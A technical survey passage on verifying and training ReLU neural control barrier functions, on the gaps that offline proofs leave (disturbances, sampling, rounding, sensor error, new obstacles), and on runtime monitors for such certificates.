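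Methods that check each linear region of the network are better suited to small margins, and the number of regions does not depend on the dynamics. If the state moves along the boundary, so that db/dt is exactly zero, any slack in the bounds leaves the cells there permanently undecided. An exact method can still finish if the dynamics are linear or polynomial, though dReal has the same difficulty with a zero margin.

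Adding state variables makes both methods harder to apply, but a uniform grid grows quickly even when the network is tiny. LightCROWN uses 600 cells per dimension for the pendulum, or 360,000 in total. The same resolution for the quadrotor would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ cells, so its grid has only six per dimension, or 46,656 in total. Splitting one of those cells in half along every dimension produces 64 smaller cells. The quadrotor's network has eight neurons, and a ReLU network of that size could have at most 2⁸ = 256 linear regions.

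## Training networks that are easier to verify

The same verifier can take seconds on one network and hours on another of the same size, so engineers can reduce its running time by changing how they train the network. The simplest change is to add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. Other methods penalise networks with many boundary regions or train directly on a verifier's bounds. However, making the proof easier may shrink the certified set D.

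### Adding counterexamples to the training data

FOSSIL and SEEV both train in a loop, adding the verifier's counterexamples to the training data before each new round. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls this pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it "surprisingly works" for many kinds of certificate.

A one-variable example shows how such a loop can run forever. Suppose the state is a single number x, states with x > 1 are unsafe, and the network is b(x) = c − x with one adjustable number c. D is then the set x ≤ c, so containment requires c ≤ 1. The optimiser chooses the largest c for which b is at most zero at every unsafe sample, and the verifier returns the midpoint between 1 and c as the next sample. If the first unsafe sample is at 2, c takes the values 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … It approaches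 1 without reaching it, so every candidate is invalid.

A margin solves the problem here. If b must be at most −0.1 at the unsafe samples, c takes the values 1.9, 1.35, 1.075 and 0.9375, and the last is valid. However, D then ends at 0.9375 instead of 1.

Training larger networks can get stuck in other ways. Correcting b at one state changes it at others, and a small network may be unable to represent any valid barrier. In the SEEV experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the success of training with counterexamples varied by network. All three runs passed for a Darboux network with two layers of 8 neurons, while a hi-ord8 network with four layers of 8 never passed. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the tool FOSSIL on each of several systems. FOSSIL failed three times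 on a six-dimensional linear system and twice on an eight-dimensional one, where it needed 17 rounds on average.

Each round requires time for verification as well as training. SEEV avoids some of these checks by first testing b on representative samples and running the verifier only if b has the right sign at all of them. The verifier lists every boundary region before checking any, so a failed round can take almost as long as a proof. SEEV took a minute to verify one spacecraft barrier. At that rate, verifying in 50 rounds would add 50 minutes to the training time.

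### A training loop with bound propagation

Wang and colleagues put their bound-propagation verifier inside the training loop. Let ρ(x) be the distance from a safe state x to the nearest unsafe state. The loss at a safe sample is the absolute value of

min{ ρ(x) − b(x), max over u in U of ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + 0.5b(x) − 0.05 }.

This is zero only if both quantities are at least zero and one of them equals zero. The barrier inequality then holds with a margin of 0.05, and b is as large as the two limits allow, which favours a large D. At an unsafe sample, the loss is max(0, b(x) + 0.05).

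Early in training, the gradient of b is unreliable, and using it to choose the best input can cause a deadlock where improvements at some states cause violations at others. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network to choose the input used in the loss.

The verifier runs every 20 epochs (passes through the data). It splits each undecided box down to a minimum size, and training then adds the centres of the boxes that still fail to its data. A centre may satisfy the conditions, since a box can fail merely because its bounds are loose. The margin also helps here by leaving room for loose bounds, but Wang and colleagues note that it makes D smaller. The conference version of their paper suggests that training on the worst state near each sample could also help the loop converge.

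For the inverted pendulum, a network trained for 200 epochs on fixed data still had violations, which appeared when it was tested on a denser set of states. With the loop, the network passed after 240 epochs. The whole run took 1,214 seconds, and twelve checks of average length would take only about 195 of those. The loop with an SMT solver ran for 5,312 seconds without success, and its last network still violated the barrier inequality at 0.77% of the test states. Another neural method, which has no verifier, finished in 585 seconds, but its barrier is invalid because it had violations at about 13 of a million test states.

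Wang and colleagues state that memory and time grow exponentially with the number of state variables. They do not measure this growth, but their box sizes indicate how fast it could be. Reaching the minimum size takes six halvings along each dimension, so one starting box can be cut into as many as 64² = 4,096 pieces for the pendulum, which has two state variables. The maximum would be about 17 million pieces with four state variables and 69 billion with six, though a box that passes before reaching the minimum size is cut into far fewer.

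### SEEV's penalty on boundary regions

Exact verification takes less work when fewer linear regions meet the boundary of D. SEEV therefore adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the activation patterns of nearby boundary samples. The other two terms are the usual penalties for a wrong sign of b and for violations of the barrier inequality.

The obvious way to compare two patterns is to count the neurons that are on in one and off in the other. This count does not work as a training loss, because it stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient gives the optimiser no direction. SEEV replaces the on/off state of a neuron with weighted sum z by a sigmoid,

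σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏᶻ),

which is close to 1 when z is well above zero and close to 0 when z is well below. The number k sets how sharply it switches. Let φ(x) be the list of these values for all neurons at the state x. The penalty then takes three steps:

1. Keep the training samples near the boundary, where |b(x)| is at most some threshold. The experiments use a threshold of 1.
2. Group these samples into N clusters with an unsupervised learning method. The experiments use five clusters.
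3. For each cluster T, average ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² over all pairs of samples x and x′ in T. The penalty is the mean of these averages over the N clusters.

In symbols,

penalty = (1/N) Σ_T (1/|T|²) Σ_{x, x′ in T} ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖².

The three-neuron network from the first section has boundary points at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), one on each straight piece. With k = 4, the squared difference between the first two is 0.96, close to the true count of one differing neuron. Between the last two it is 2.00, which matches the true count of two. The penalty is 0.87 if all three points are in one cluster and zero if each is in its own. Clustering therefore lets distant parts of the boundary have different patterns, which the boundary needs in order to bend around an obstacle.

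A low penalty does not guarantee few regions. Suppose we divide neuron 2's input weights and constant by 100 and multiply its output weight by 100. This leaves b and its linear regions unchanged, but the neuron's weighted sum is now close to zero at all three points, so its sigmoid is close to 0.5 and its contribution to the penalty almost disappears. Training could lower the penalty this way, so one has to count the regions afterwards.

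The sharpness k also needs careful tuning. On the spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons, raising k from 1 to 4 reduced the average number of boundary regions from 3,842 to 3,265, and all runs passed. At k = 8, only one run in three passed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to exploding gradients.

### What the penalty did to region counts and coverage

Zhang and colleagues measure *coverage*, the share of the safe set C that D contains. The table lists the number of boundary regions at each penalty strength. The last column gives coverage at strength 50 divided by coverage without the penalty.

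| System | Layers × neurons per layer | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 | Coverage, no penalty | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2 × 8 | 26 | 25 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 89.46% | 1.006 |
| Aircraft | 2 × 16 | 116 | 119 | 111 | 98 | 83.74% | 1.055 |
| Aircraft | 4 × 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 91.94% | 0.937 |
| Aircraft | 4 × 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 87.81% | 1.038 |
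| Spacecraft | 2 × 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 98.58% | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 4 × 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 98.64% | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 2 × 16 | timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | none | none |

The spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons went from 6,371 boundary regions to 627 with the same coverage. The paper's text gives the first figure as 6,218, which its table lists at strength 1, but the reduction is about tenfold either way.

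Training the spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons produced a verified barrier only with the penalty; without it, the verifier timed out. SEEV's search took about 9 milliseconds per region on the 4 × 8 network, which has the same total number of neurons. At that rate, 204,175 regions would take about half an hour per round and 13,930 about two minutes.

Coverage did change for the aircraft. At the strongest setting, the 4 × 8 network lost two thirds of its regions, and its coverage fell from about 92% to 86%. The other three networks gained coverage. The penalty does not reward a larger D, so the gains probably come from variation between training runs, and some of the loss may too. The paper reports no spread for these figures.

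Simple geometry suggests why removing many regions can reduce coverage so little. Each boundary region contributes one flat piece to the boundary of D. If the unsafe set is a disc in the plane, the boundary has to enclose it in a polygon. A square drawn tightly around the disc has 27% more area than the disc, a regular octagon 5.5% more and a 16-sided polygon 1.3% more. Going from 16 sides to 8 therefore adds much less area than going from 8 to 4. The aircraft network that lost coverage had only 13 regions left to surround the trunk at every heading.

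Coverage is also an insensitive measure for the spacecraft. The unsafe ball has radius 0.25 in a box 10 units wide, so it fills less than 0.01% of the space of positions. At 98.64% coverage, D leaves out about 200 times the ball's volume. If D left out twice as much, coverage would still be 97.3%. The paper reports the coverage ratio as 1. If that figure is accurate only to the nearest percent, the excluded part could have grown by a third without changing the reported ratio.

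Coverage also does not measure how close D is to the largest set that any controller could keep invariant, because C includes states from which no controller can keep the system safe. Wang and colleagues compare their set with a numerical approximation of that largest set. This comparison is more informative, but the approximation requires a grid over the whole state space, so it is practical only for small systems.

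### Training on bounds instead of states

A network can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify. For example, a network might output 2 + 3max(0, x) − 3max(0, −x) − 2x, which simplifies to 2 + x. For x between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives this exact minimum on the short form, but on the long form it proves only that the output is at least −3. A loss computed at individual states is the same for both forms because their outputs agree everywhere.

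*Certified training* includes the bound in the loss. Linear bounds are computed with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so an optimiser can differentiate them and adjust the weights to tighten them. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on boxes of states and split the boxes whose bounds still fail. Their loss also penalises actual violations found by a search. A separate verifier then checks the finished network, starting from the boxes that training produced.

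Shi and colleagues trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions, in discrete time. Their largest test was a planar quadrotor whose controller sees only part of the state. Verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for an earlier network trained on counterexamples, and the certified region was 164 times as large. So easier verification does not always mean a smaller region. They argue that the difficulty of verification had limited the size of earlier regions. But they needed an extra loss term that rewards a large region, since a vanishingly small one would satisfy the other terms. A tutorial on the verifier they used, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), shows how to state the CBF condition for it, but its training example is again a quadrotor, with a fivefold speed-up.

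Kranzlmüller and colleagues apply the idea to barriers for closed-loop systems. Their loss uses bounds on b over the starting and unsafe sets and on db/dt over sets that enclose the boundary. A loss of zero therefore proves that the barrier is valid, with no separate verification. Training succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 systems with up to nine state variables. On the eight-dimensional linear system, it took one second on average, compared with 48 seconds for FOSSIL.

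For every system with four or more state variables, the network was a single affine function with no hidden neurons, so the boundary of D was a single flat surface. On a four-dimensional system, this function passed every time in about a second. With one hidden layer of 8 neurons, between 40% and 90% of runs passed, depending on how finely the program divided the boundary, and the average time rose to between 47 and 362 seconds. But the affine function failed in every run on a two-dimensional system with exponential and sine terms. The training loss also has no term that rewards a large D, and training stops at the first valid certificate.

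None of these experiments trains a ReLU barrier for a system with a free input. Even with a fixed controller, corners would affect the result. Bound propagation cannot verify the earlier wedge b(x) = min(2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁) with velocity (1, 1) at its tip, however small the cells are. Cutting off the tip with the conditions x₁ ≥ 0.1 and x₂ ≥ 0.1 replaces one sharp corner with three gentler ones. If b is now the minimum of the original two functions, x₁ − 0.1 and x₂ − 0.1, each component of its gradient jumps by only 1 at a corner instead of 3. Bounding the components separately then proves db/dt ≥ 0 in any cell small enough to contain just one corner. However, the boundary of D now has four pieces instead of two. Training for bound propagation can therefore increase the number of boundary regions, which makes exact verification harder.

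## What an offline proof does not cover

A verified barrier guarantees safety in a mathematical model where the equations of motion are exact, the controller acts continuously on the true state, arithmetic has no rounding, and the obstacles never change. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real aircraft. A proof that leaves a margin can cover small deviations from them if the maximum size of those deviations is known.

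The margins are easy to compute for a simple vehicle that can move in the plane in any direction at speed up to 1, so dx/dt = u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Let b be the three-neuron network from the first section. Near the corner (1, 1), b equals 2 − 2x₁ below the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and 2 − x₁ − x₂ above it. The longest gradient has length 2, so b changes by at most 2 per unit of distance.

### Disturbances and model error

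Both papers by Zhang and colleagues assume that f and g are known. In the aircraft example, the modelled speed is 1, so an aircraft pointed straight at the trunk has to start turning at least 0.66 from the trunk's centre. If the true speed is 1.1, the tightest turn has radius 1.1 and the minimum distance rises to √(1.3² − 1.1²) ≈ 0.69. An aircraft that starts turning at 0.67, which is safe in the model, would then hit the tree.

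Suppose the true motion is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance of size at most δ. In a region where b has gradient w, the disturbance adds w · d to db/dt. The worst case is a d that points directly against w, which subtracts ‖w‖δ. At the boundary, b therefore cannot fall if

w · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ ‖w‖δ.

For the vehicle with δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 on the vertical piece of the boundary and 0.14 on the slanting pieces. Since w is constant on each linear region, an exact verifier only has to subtract a constant from each region's inequality. An error in g also fits this form, but its effect grows with the size of the input.

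The vehicle can resist less disturbance at a corner than on a flat piece. On a flat piece, it can resist any disturbance of size up to 1 by moving straight inwards. At the corner (1, 1), a single input has to leave enough margin for both gradients, whose directions are 45° apart. The best input points halfway between them and can resist disturbances only up to cos 22.5° ≈ 0.92.

A proof that some input achieves the margin does not ensure that the safety filter will apply that input. The filter changes the proposed input as little as possible, so its output often satisfies the constraint with no room to spare. The constraint must therefore also include the term ‖w‖δ. Without it, and with α(b) = b, the filter guarantees only db/dt ≥ −b − 0.2 when δ = 0.1. Then b can fall to −0.2 but no lower, if the filter can also satisfy its constraint just outside D. An engineer may accept this if the larger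 set where b ≥ −0.2 lies inside C, which a verifier can check offline.

*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines robust CBFs in general but requires them to be continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks. Discrete-time conditions do not need the gradient, and *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) verifies barriers under bounded disturbances without fixing a controller. For Lyapunov-type functions, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* shows how to run the verifier over a box of states and disturbances together. This handles disturbances that enter the dynamics in complicated ways, but each disturbance adds a dimension to the search.

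All of these methods need a bound on the disturbance. In *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) remove the need to know this bound by adding a reciprocal term to the barrier condition. Such terms grow as the state approaches the boundary, so an actuator with limits may be unable to supply the required input. A second version of their method estimates the disturbance while the system runs, which makes the controller less conservative.

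### Inputs that stay fixed between samples

A digital controller measures the state every T seconds and holds its input constant in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that satisfying the barrier inequality only at the sampled states does not ensure safety.

Suppose the vehicle is at (0.95, 0), where b = 0.1, and the filter uses α(b) = 20b. The inequality allows db/dt = −2, which is full speed towards the boundary. If T = 0.1, the vehicle reaches (1.05, 0) before the next sample, and b falls to −0.1. This fall of 0.2 is the largest possible and equals the gradient length times the speed times T.

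For a smooth b there is a more precise estimate. If M bounds the size of the second derivative of b along the motion, then after a time τ

b ≥ b(x_k) + τ db/dt − ½Mτ²,

where x_k is the sampled state and db/dt is its value there. With the sign convention used here, Breeden and colleagues show that b stays at or above zero for the whole interval if the input satisfies

db/dt ≥ −b(x_k)/T + ½MT.

At (0.95, 0), M is zero because b is affine and the velocity is constant. The condition limits the vehicle's speed towards the boundary to 0.5, and the vehicle arrives exactly at x₁ = 1.

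Breeden and colleagues compared such margins for a unicycle steering around an obstacle of radius 10 with T = 0.1. An earlier formula gave a margin of 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ in the barrier inequality. Their own formulas gave 570 using Lipschitz constants and 0.13 using the second derivative. The second-derivative formula also lets the unicycle go closer to the obstacle. The strip the unicycle may have to avoid, measured by the barrier's value, shrinks with T², from a width of 0.013 for T = 0.1 to 0.00013 for T = 0.01. For the Lipschitz formula, the widths are at least 0.54 and 0.054. In a simulation, the unicycle got through a corridor 0.3 wide only with the second-derivative formula.

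A margin proved offline determines how slowly the controller may sample. Suppose that at every state in D some allowed input achieves db/dt ≥ −Γb + m, for positive constants Γ and m. Then Breeden and colleagues' condition has a solution at every state in D for any sampling period T up to the smaller of 1/Γ and 2m/M. With Γ = 1, m = 0.1 and M = 2, this guarantees a solution for sampling periods up to 0.1 seconds.

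The second-order estimate fails at a corner. Suppose the vehicle starts at (1, 0.95), on the vertical piece of the boundary, and moves straight up at speed 1. At first db/dt = 0, so the filter allows the motion. After 0.05 seconds the vehicle passes the corner, where the gradient jumps from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1), and b starts falling at rate 1. By the next sample, b = −0.05. If the vehicle had started just below the corner, b would have fallen by almost 0.1.

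The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so an engineer who computed M region by region would get M = 0 and add no margin. Breeden and colleagues ignore sets of measure zero when they compute M, which is valid because they assume that the gradient of b is locally Lipschitz. That assumption fails for a ReLU network, where the corners have measure zero but cause the whole fall. Shortening the sampling interval T also helps less at a corner, where the worst fall is proportional to T, than on a smooth boundary, where it is proportional to T². If the vehicle moved along a tangent to the unit disc instead, it would be only 0.005 outside after 0.1 seconds and 0.00005 outside after 0.01 seconds.

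Newer work keeps the smoothness assumption. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) adds the same ½MT correction and extends it to barriers whose first derivative does not depend on the input. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) assumes Lipschitz Lie derivatives, an assumption that also fails at a corner.

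*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a method that suits ReLU networks better because it only requires b to be continuous. The controller predicts the state at the next sample and compares the value of b there with its current value, with a buffer for what happens in between. In 0.1 seconds the vehicle can move out and back by at most 0.05, so the bound on the gradient ensures that b dips at most 0.1 below the lower of its two sampled values. Keeping b ≥ 0.1 at the samples therefore keeps b nonnegative throughout, even where the network has corners. However, the input u now passes through the network, so the filter's constraint is no longer linear in u.

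### The filter at and near corners

The filter that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023 handles a corner by solving one quadratic program for each adjoining region, with constraints that keep the state in that region. It then applies the solution closest to the proposed input.

Suppose the vehicle is exactly at (1, 1) and another controller proposes u = (0, 1). For the region below the diagonal, u₁ must be at most zero and u₂ at most u₁, and the allowed input closest to the proposal is (0, 0). For the region above, u₁ + u₂ must be at most zero and u₂ at least u₁, and the closest allowed input is (−0.5, 0.5). The second input is closer to the proposal, so the filter applies it and the vehicle slides along the slanting piece of the boundary.

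However, a sampled state almost never lies exactly on a corner. The state (1, 0.95) lies in only one region, so the filter solves a single program with no constraint on leaving that region. It passes the proposed input (0, 1) unchanged, and the vehicle overshoots as before.

One remedy is to count a neuron as switching whenever its weighted sum z could reach zero before the next sample. Here z = x₁ − x₂ = 0.05, and it can change by up to 0.14 in 0.1 seconds. The filter can require z to be nonnegative at the end of the interval, which means u₂ − u₁ ≤ 0.5. The closest input is then (0, 0.5), which brings the vehicle exactly to the corner at the next sample, where b = 0.

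The program can also have no solution even when the barrier is valid. Let the state be a single number x with dx/dt = 5 − 4x + u, let u lie between −1 and 1, and let b = 1 − x. At the boundary x = 1, the input −1 stops the motion, so a verifier that checks only the boundary accepts b. Inside D, the best input gives db/dt = −4b. With α(b) = b, the filter's program therefore has no solution anywhere in the interior, but with α(b) = 4b it has one throughout D. The engineer has to verify the inequality throughout D with the same α that the filter will use.

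Where b is a maximum, switching between regions can take the state outside D. In the earlier example, b = max(x₁, x₂), dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = −u − 0.5. When the proposal is −0.2, the filter applies u = 0 on one side of the diagonal and u = −0.5 on the other. Applying u = 0 from the origin for T = 0.1 takes the state to (0, −0.05). If a sensor error of about 0.05 then places the measured state on the other side of the diagonal, the filter applies u = −0.5 and the state moves to (−0.05, −0.05), which is outside D.

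Theorems about discontinuous controllers differ on whether they cover such alternation between regions. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (2022) proves safety for trajectories that follow the input chosen at each moment. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) requires safety for all *Filippov solutions*, which may also follow averages of the nearby velocities. This stricter standard is the better guide for noisy hardware. A filter can also reduce the risk by storing its last region and switching only when the state is clearly in another.

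Computing time adds a further delay. If k neurons count as switching, the filter may have to solve 2ᵏ programs, or 32 for five neurons. The remedy for near-corners increases k. The 2023 paper reports no solving times for the filter. If the vehicle waits 0.02 seconds for an answer, b can change by 0.04 in that time. According to Breeden and colleagues, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) handles such delays with reachable sets, which are the sets of states the system could be in by the time the input takes effect.

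### Rounding in the network and in the verifier

A network that is correct in exact arithmetic can give wrong values on a computer because of rounding. For example, b(x) = 10⁸ − max(0, x + 10⁸) equals −x whenever x ≥ −10⁸. But single-precision numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so at x = 3 the computer rounds x + 10⁸ to 10⁸ and returns 0 instead of −3.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did something similar to image classifiers. A formally verified program using exact arithmetic issued certificates guaranteeing that no small change to an image would alter its classification. For three normally trained networks, a search at the standard sizes of change found no false certificates. Murray then added a bias of 10⁶ to each neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to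 98.33%, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates were now false. The same kind of modification produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates for the other two networks.

Rounding is therefore a minor problem for an ordinary network unless an attacker can choose the weights, which makes it serious. Murray handles this by bounding the error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most about the norm of its weight matrix, then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The theory covers ReLU networks, because computing max(0, z) involves no rounding, but does not cover tanh networks.

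The same recurrence would give a bound E on the error in b. With 32 neurons and moderate weights in single precision, E should be around a millionth. Requiring the computed b to be at least E then ensures that the true b is nonnegative. The gradient must be handled separately, because a tiny error in a neuron's weighted sum near zero can select the wrong region and change the gradient by the full difference between the two regions' gradients. Counting a neuron as switching whenever its weighted sum is within its error bound of zero avoids this.

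The verifier is also subject to rounding error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents inputs that show two verifiers are unsound, and Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between the soundness of verifiers in theory and in practice. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 program uses a standard linear-program solver, which works in floating-point arithmetic. A margin on db/dt covers small errors in the computed minimum, but it does not help if the solver wrongly reports that a region misses the boundary, because the program then never checks that region. A simple precaution is to also check regions that come within a small tolerance of b = 0.

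Another option is to verify the deployed code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers for this purpose. These tools scale poorly to large networks, and earlier studies found that they gave many incorrect results in some settings.

### Sensor errors and new obstacles

If a sensor reports the vehicle's position with an error of at most ε, the true b can be up to 2ε lower than the computed value. The error can also make the filter use the wrong region. If the vehicle is at (1, 1) but the sensor reports (1, 0.95), the filter allows it to move straight up, and b immediately falls at rate 1.

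A robust filter needs one input that works for every state within ε of the measurement, and a verifier can check offline that such an input exists. LightCROWN already looks for one input that works throughout a cell, so enlarging every cell by ε on each side would cover the sensor error, as long as the program treats every neuron that switches in the enlarged cell as undecided. This works only while the error stays below ε, and a blocked camera or a lost satellite signal can cause a larger error.

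Such a margin does not help with a second tree that appears after the engineer has verified the barrier. If its trunk lies inside D, containment fails. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for discrete-time systems with a neural controller. Its program draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the old certificate outside it. Inside the box, the program first tries to adjust only the certificate. If that fails, it tries adjusting the controller as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both locally. It also checks that trajectories cannot become unsafe as they enter or leave the box.

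In tests on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, every repair succeeded, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Lv and colleagues intend the method for lasting changes in places such as mines, where a vehicle meets the same obstacle repeatedly. An aircraft that cannot stop needs another safe manoeuvre while the repair runs. The method also depends on a perception system to detect the obstacle.

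### Adding up the margins

The vehicle can take all the bounded errors into account at once. Let it face disturbances of size up to 0.1, sample every 0.1 seconds and measure its position to within 0.02. With the disturbance its speed can reach 1.1, so b can dip by 0.11 between samples. The controller therefore has to keep the true b at or above 0.11 at every sample. To allow for errors in its prediction, it chooses an input for which the predicted b at the next sample is at least 0.17:

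| Premise | Assumed limit | Part of the 0.17 | What to observe in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | a new input every 0.1 s | 0.11 | late or missing solutions |
| Exact state | error of at most 0.02 | 0.04 | sensor faults |
| Exact model | disturbance of at most 0.1 | 0.02 | larger disturbances |
| Exact arithmetic | single precision | about 0.000001 | changes to the code or hardware |
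| Fixed safe set | none | none | new obstacles |

Such an input always exists here. If the true b is 0.11, the measured value may be as low as 0.07, so the vehicle has to gain 0.10 in one step. It can gain 0.14 even at a corner. With a position error of 0.04 instead of 0.02, it would need to gain 0.18, and the guarantee would fail at a corner.

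## Checking certificates while the system runs

An offline proof holds only while errors in operation stay within its assumed limits, and for a large network the verifier may never finish. A *runtime monitor* helps with both problems by checking the barrier's conditions during operation, along the system's path or just ahead of it. An alarm alone does not change the system's motion, so the monitor must be combined with a way to intervene. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a safety filter as a combination of a monitor, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for overriding the proposed input.

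Programs that work on a certificate during operation differ in what a success establishes and for how long:

| What the program does | What a success establishes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates b at the current state | The state is in D | This moment only |
| Evaluates b at the predicted next state | The next state will be in D | One control step |
| Verifies the barrier conditions at every state within reach | The conditions hold wherever the system can go | Until the end of the lookahead period |
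| Repairs the barrier and verifies the result | The new barrier is valid | As long as the model and the obstacles stay the same |
| Repairs the barrier without verifying it | Nothing certain | – |

The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) accepts a proposed input if the predicted next state lies in the certified set, and otherwise applies a fixed backup controller. Checking one step ahead is enough because an offline proof covers the certificate and the backup controller. Without such a proof, the system could pass the check at every step and still reach a state where every input leads out of D.

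### Alarms from the current state

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, propose two monitors for systems whose equations are unknown. The first, CertPM, raises an alarm if the state is unsafe, if b is negative, or if b falls too fast. It estimates the rate of change from two consecutive readings, Δt apart, and requires

(bₙ₊₁ − bₙ)/Δt + bₙ ≥ 0.

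This is the barrier inequality with α(b) = b. It fails when b would reach zero within one time unit at its current rate.

In the previous section's example of a simple vehicle and a three-neuron network, b falls at rate 0.5 when the vehicle moves right at speed 0.25 in the region where b = 2 − 2x₁. The alarm goes off when b drops below 0.5, about one second before the vehicle reaches the boundary.

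A corner can remove most of this warning time. If the vehicle moves straight up at speed 1 along the line x₁ = 0.95, b stays at 0.1 until the vehicle crosses the diagonal and then falls at rate 1. The vehicle leaves D 0.1 seconds after the crossing. If readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the alarm may come only as the vehicle leaves. Yu and colleagues give an error bound for the estimated rate that shrinks with Δt, but they assume b is continuously differentiable, so the bound does not cover corners.

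The second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, how soon b could become negative, and how soon the inequality above could fail. For each event, it assumes only a limit on acceleration and searches for the motion that causes the event soonest. A vehicle 0.5 from the boundary and approaching at speed 0.25 would take 2 seconds at constant speed, but only 0.78 seconds if it accelerated at rate 1. PredPM raises an alarm when an estimate falls below a threshold that the user sets. The paper's formula for the alarm reverses this comparison, which contradicts the paper's description. The search uses gradient descent, so it can miss the fastest motion and overestimate the time left.

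### Verifying every state within reach

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, run a verifier during operation, but only on the part of the state space that the system could reach soon. For ReLU barriers their monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the state every ε seconds.
2. It steps the system's equations forward from that state, allowing every input within the known limits, and collects all the states that could result. This *lookahead region* requires the equations and the input limits but not the controller, because it covers whatever the controller might do.
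3. If the region contains no unsafe state, the verdict stays positive and the check ends.
4. If it contains one, the monitor searches the line between the current state and the unsafe state for a linear region on the boundary of D, much as SEEV does.
5. It verifies the barrier conditions in that linear region, then in neighbours whose activation patterns differ by one neuron, and so on through the lookahead region.
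6. If any linear region fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response, and the verdict stays negative from then on.

The monitor's lookahead period is 2ε + h seconds, where ε is the maximum time allowed for a check and h is the time required for the fail-safe response. One ε covers the current check, the other covers the wait for the next result, and h leaves time for the response. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if every check finishes within ε seconds, meaning that a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the trajectory for at least the next h seconds.

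#### A radius instead of the whole boundary

Suppose the vehicle's speed is at most 1, it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, and it needs 0.3 seconds to respond. The lookahead period is 0.5 seconds, so the vehicle can travel at most 0.5 from its current position. The lookahead region is therefore a disc of radius 0.5 centered on that position.

- From (0.3, 0), the nearest boundary point is 0.7 away, so there is nothing to verify.
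- From (0.7, 0), the disc meets the vertical piece of the boundary between x₂ = −0.4 and x₂ = 0.4. One of the three boundary regions needs checking, and neither corner does.
- From (0.7, 0.7), the corner (1, 1) is 0.42 away, so the monitor has to check two regions and the corner between them.

The saving grows with the network. If a boundary 10 units long consisted of 1,000 equal pieces, a stretch 0.8 units long would contain about 80 of them. The local share is smaller with more state variables. The boundary of a spacecraft barrier has five dimensions, so a patch that spans a tenth of it in each dimension covers 1/100,000 of the whole. In the barrier with 207,405 regions, that would be equivalent to about two regions, although the patch would also overlap parts of others.

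#### What each verdict means

A negative verdict means the certificate fails somewhere in the lookahead region. The system may never enter the part where the certificate fails, and even if it does, it may not reach an unsafe state.

One way to get a positive verdict is to find that the lookahead region contains no unsafe state. The system is then safe for the whole period, whatever the controller does and whether or not the barrier is valid. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses this test without any certificate. Its program switches a vehicle to a safety controller when the set of states the vehicle could soon reach touches an obstacle.

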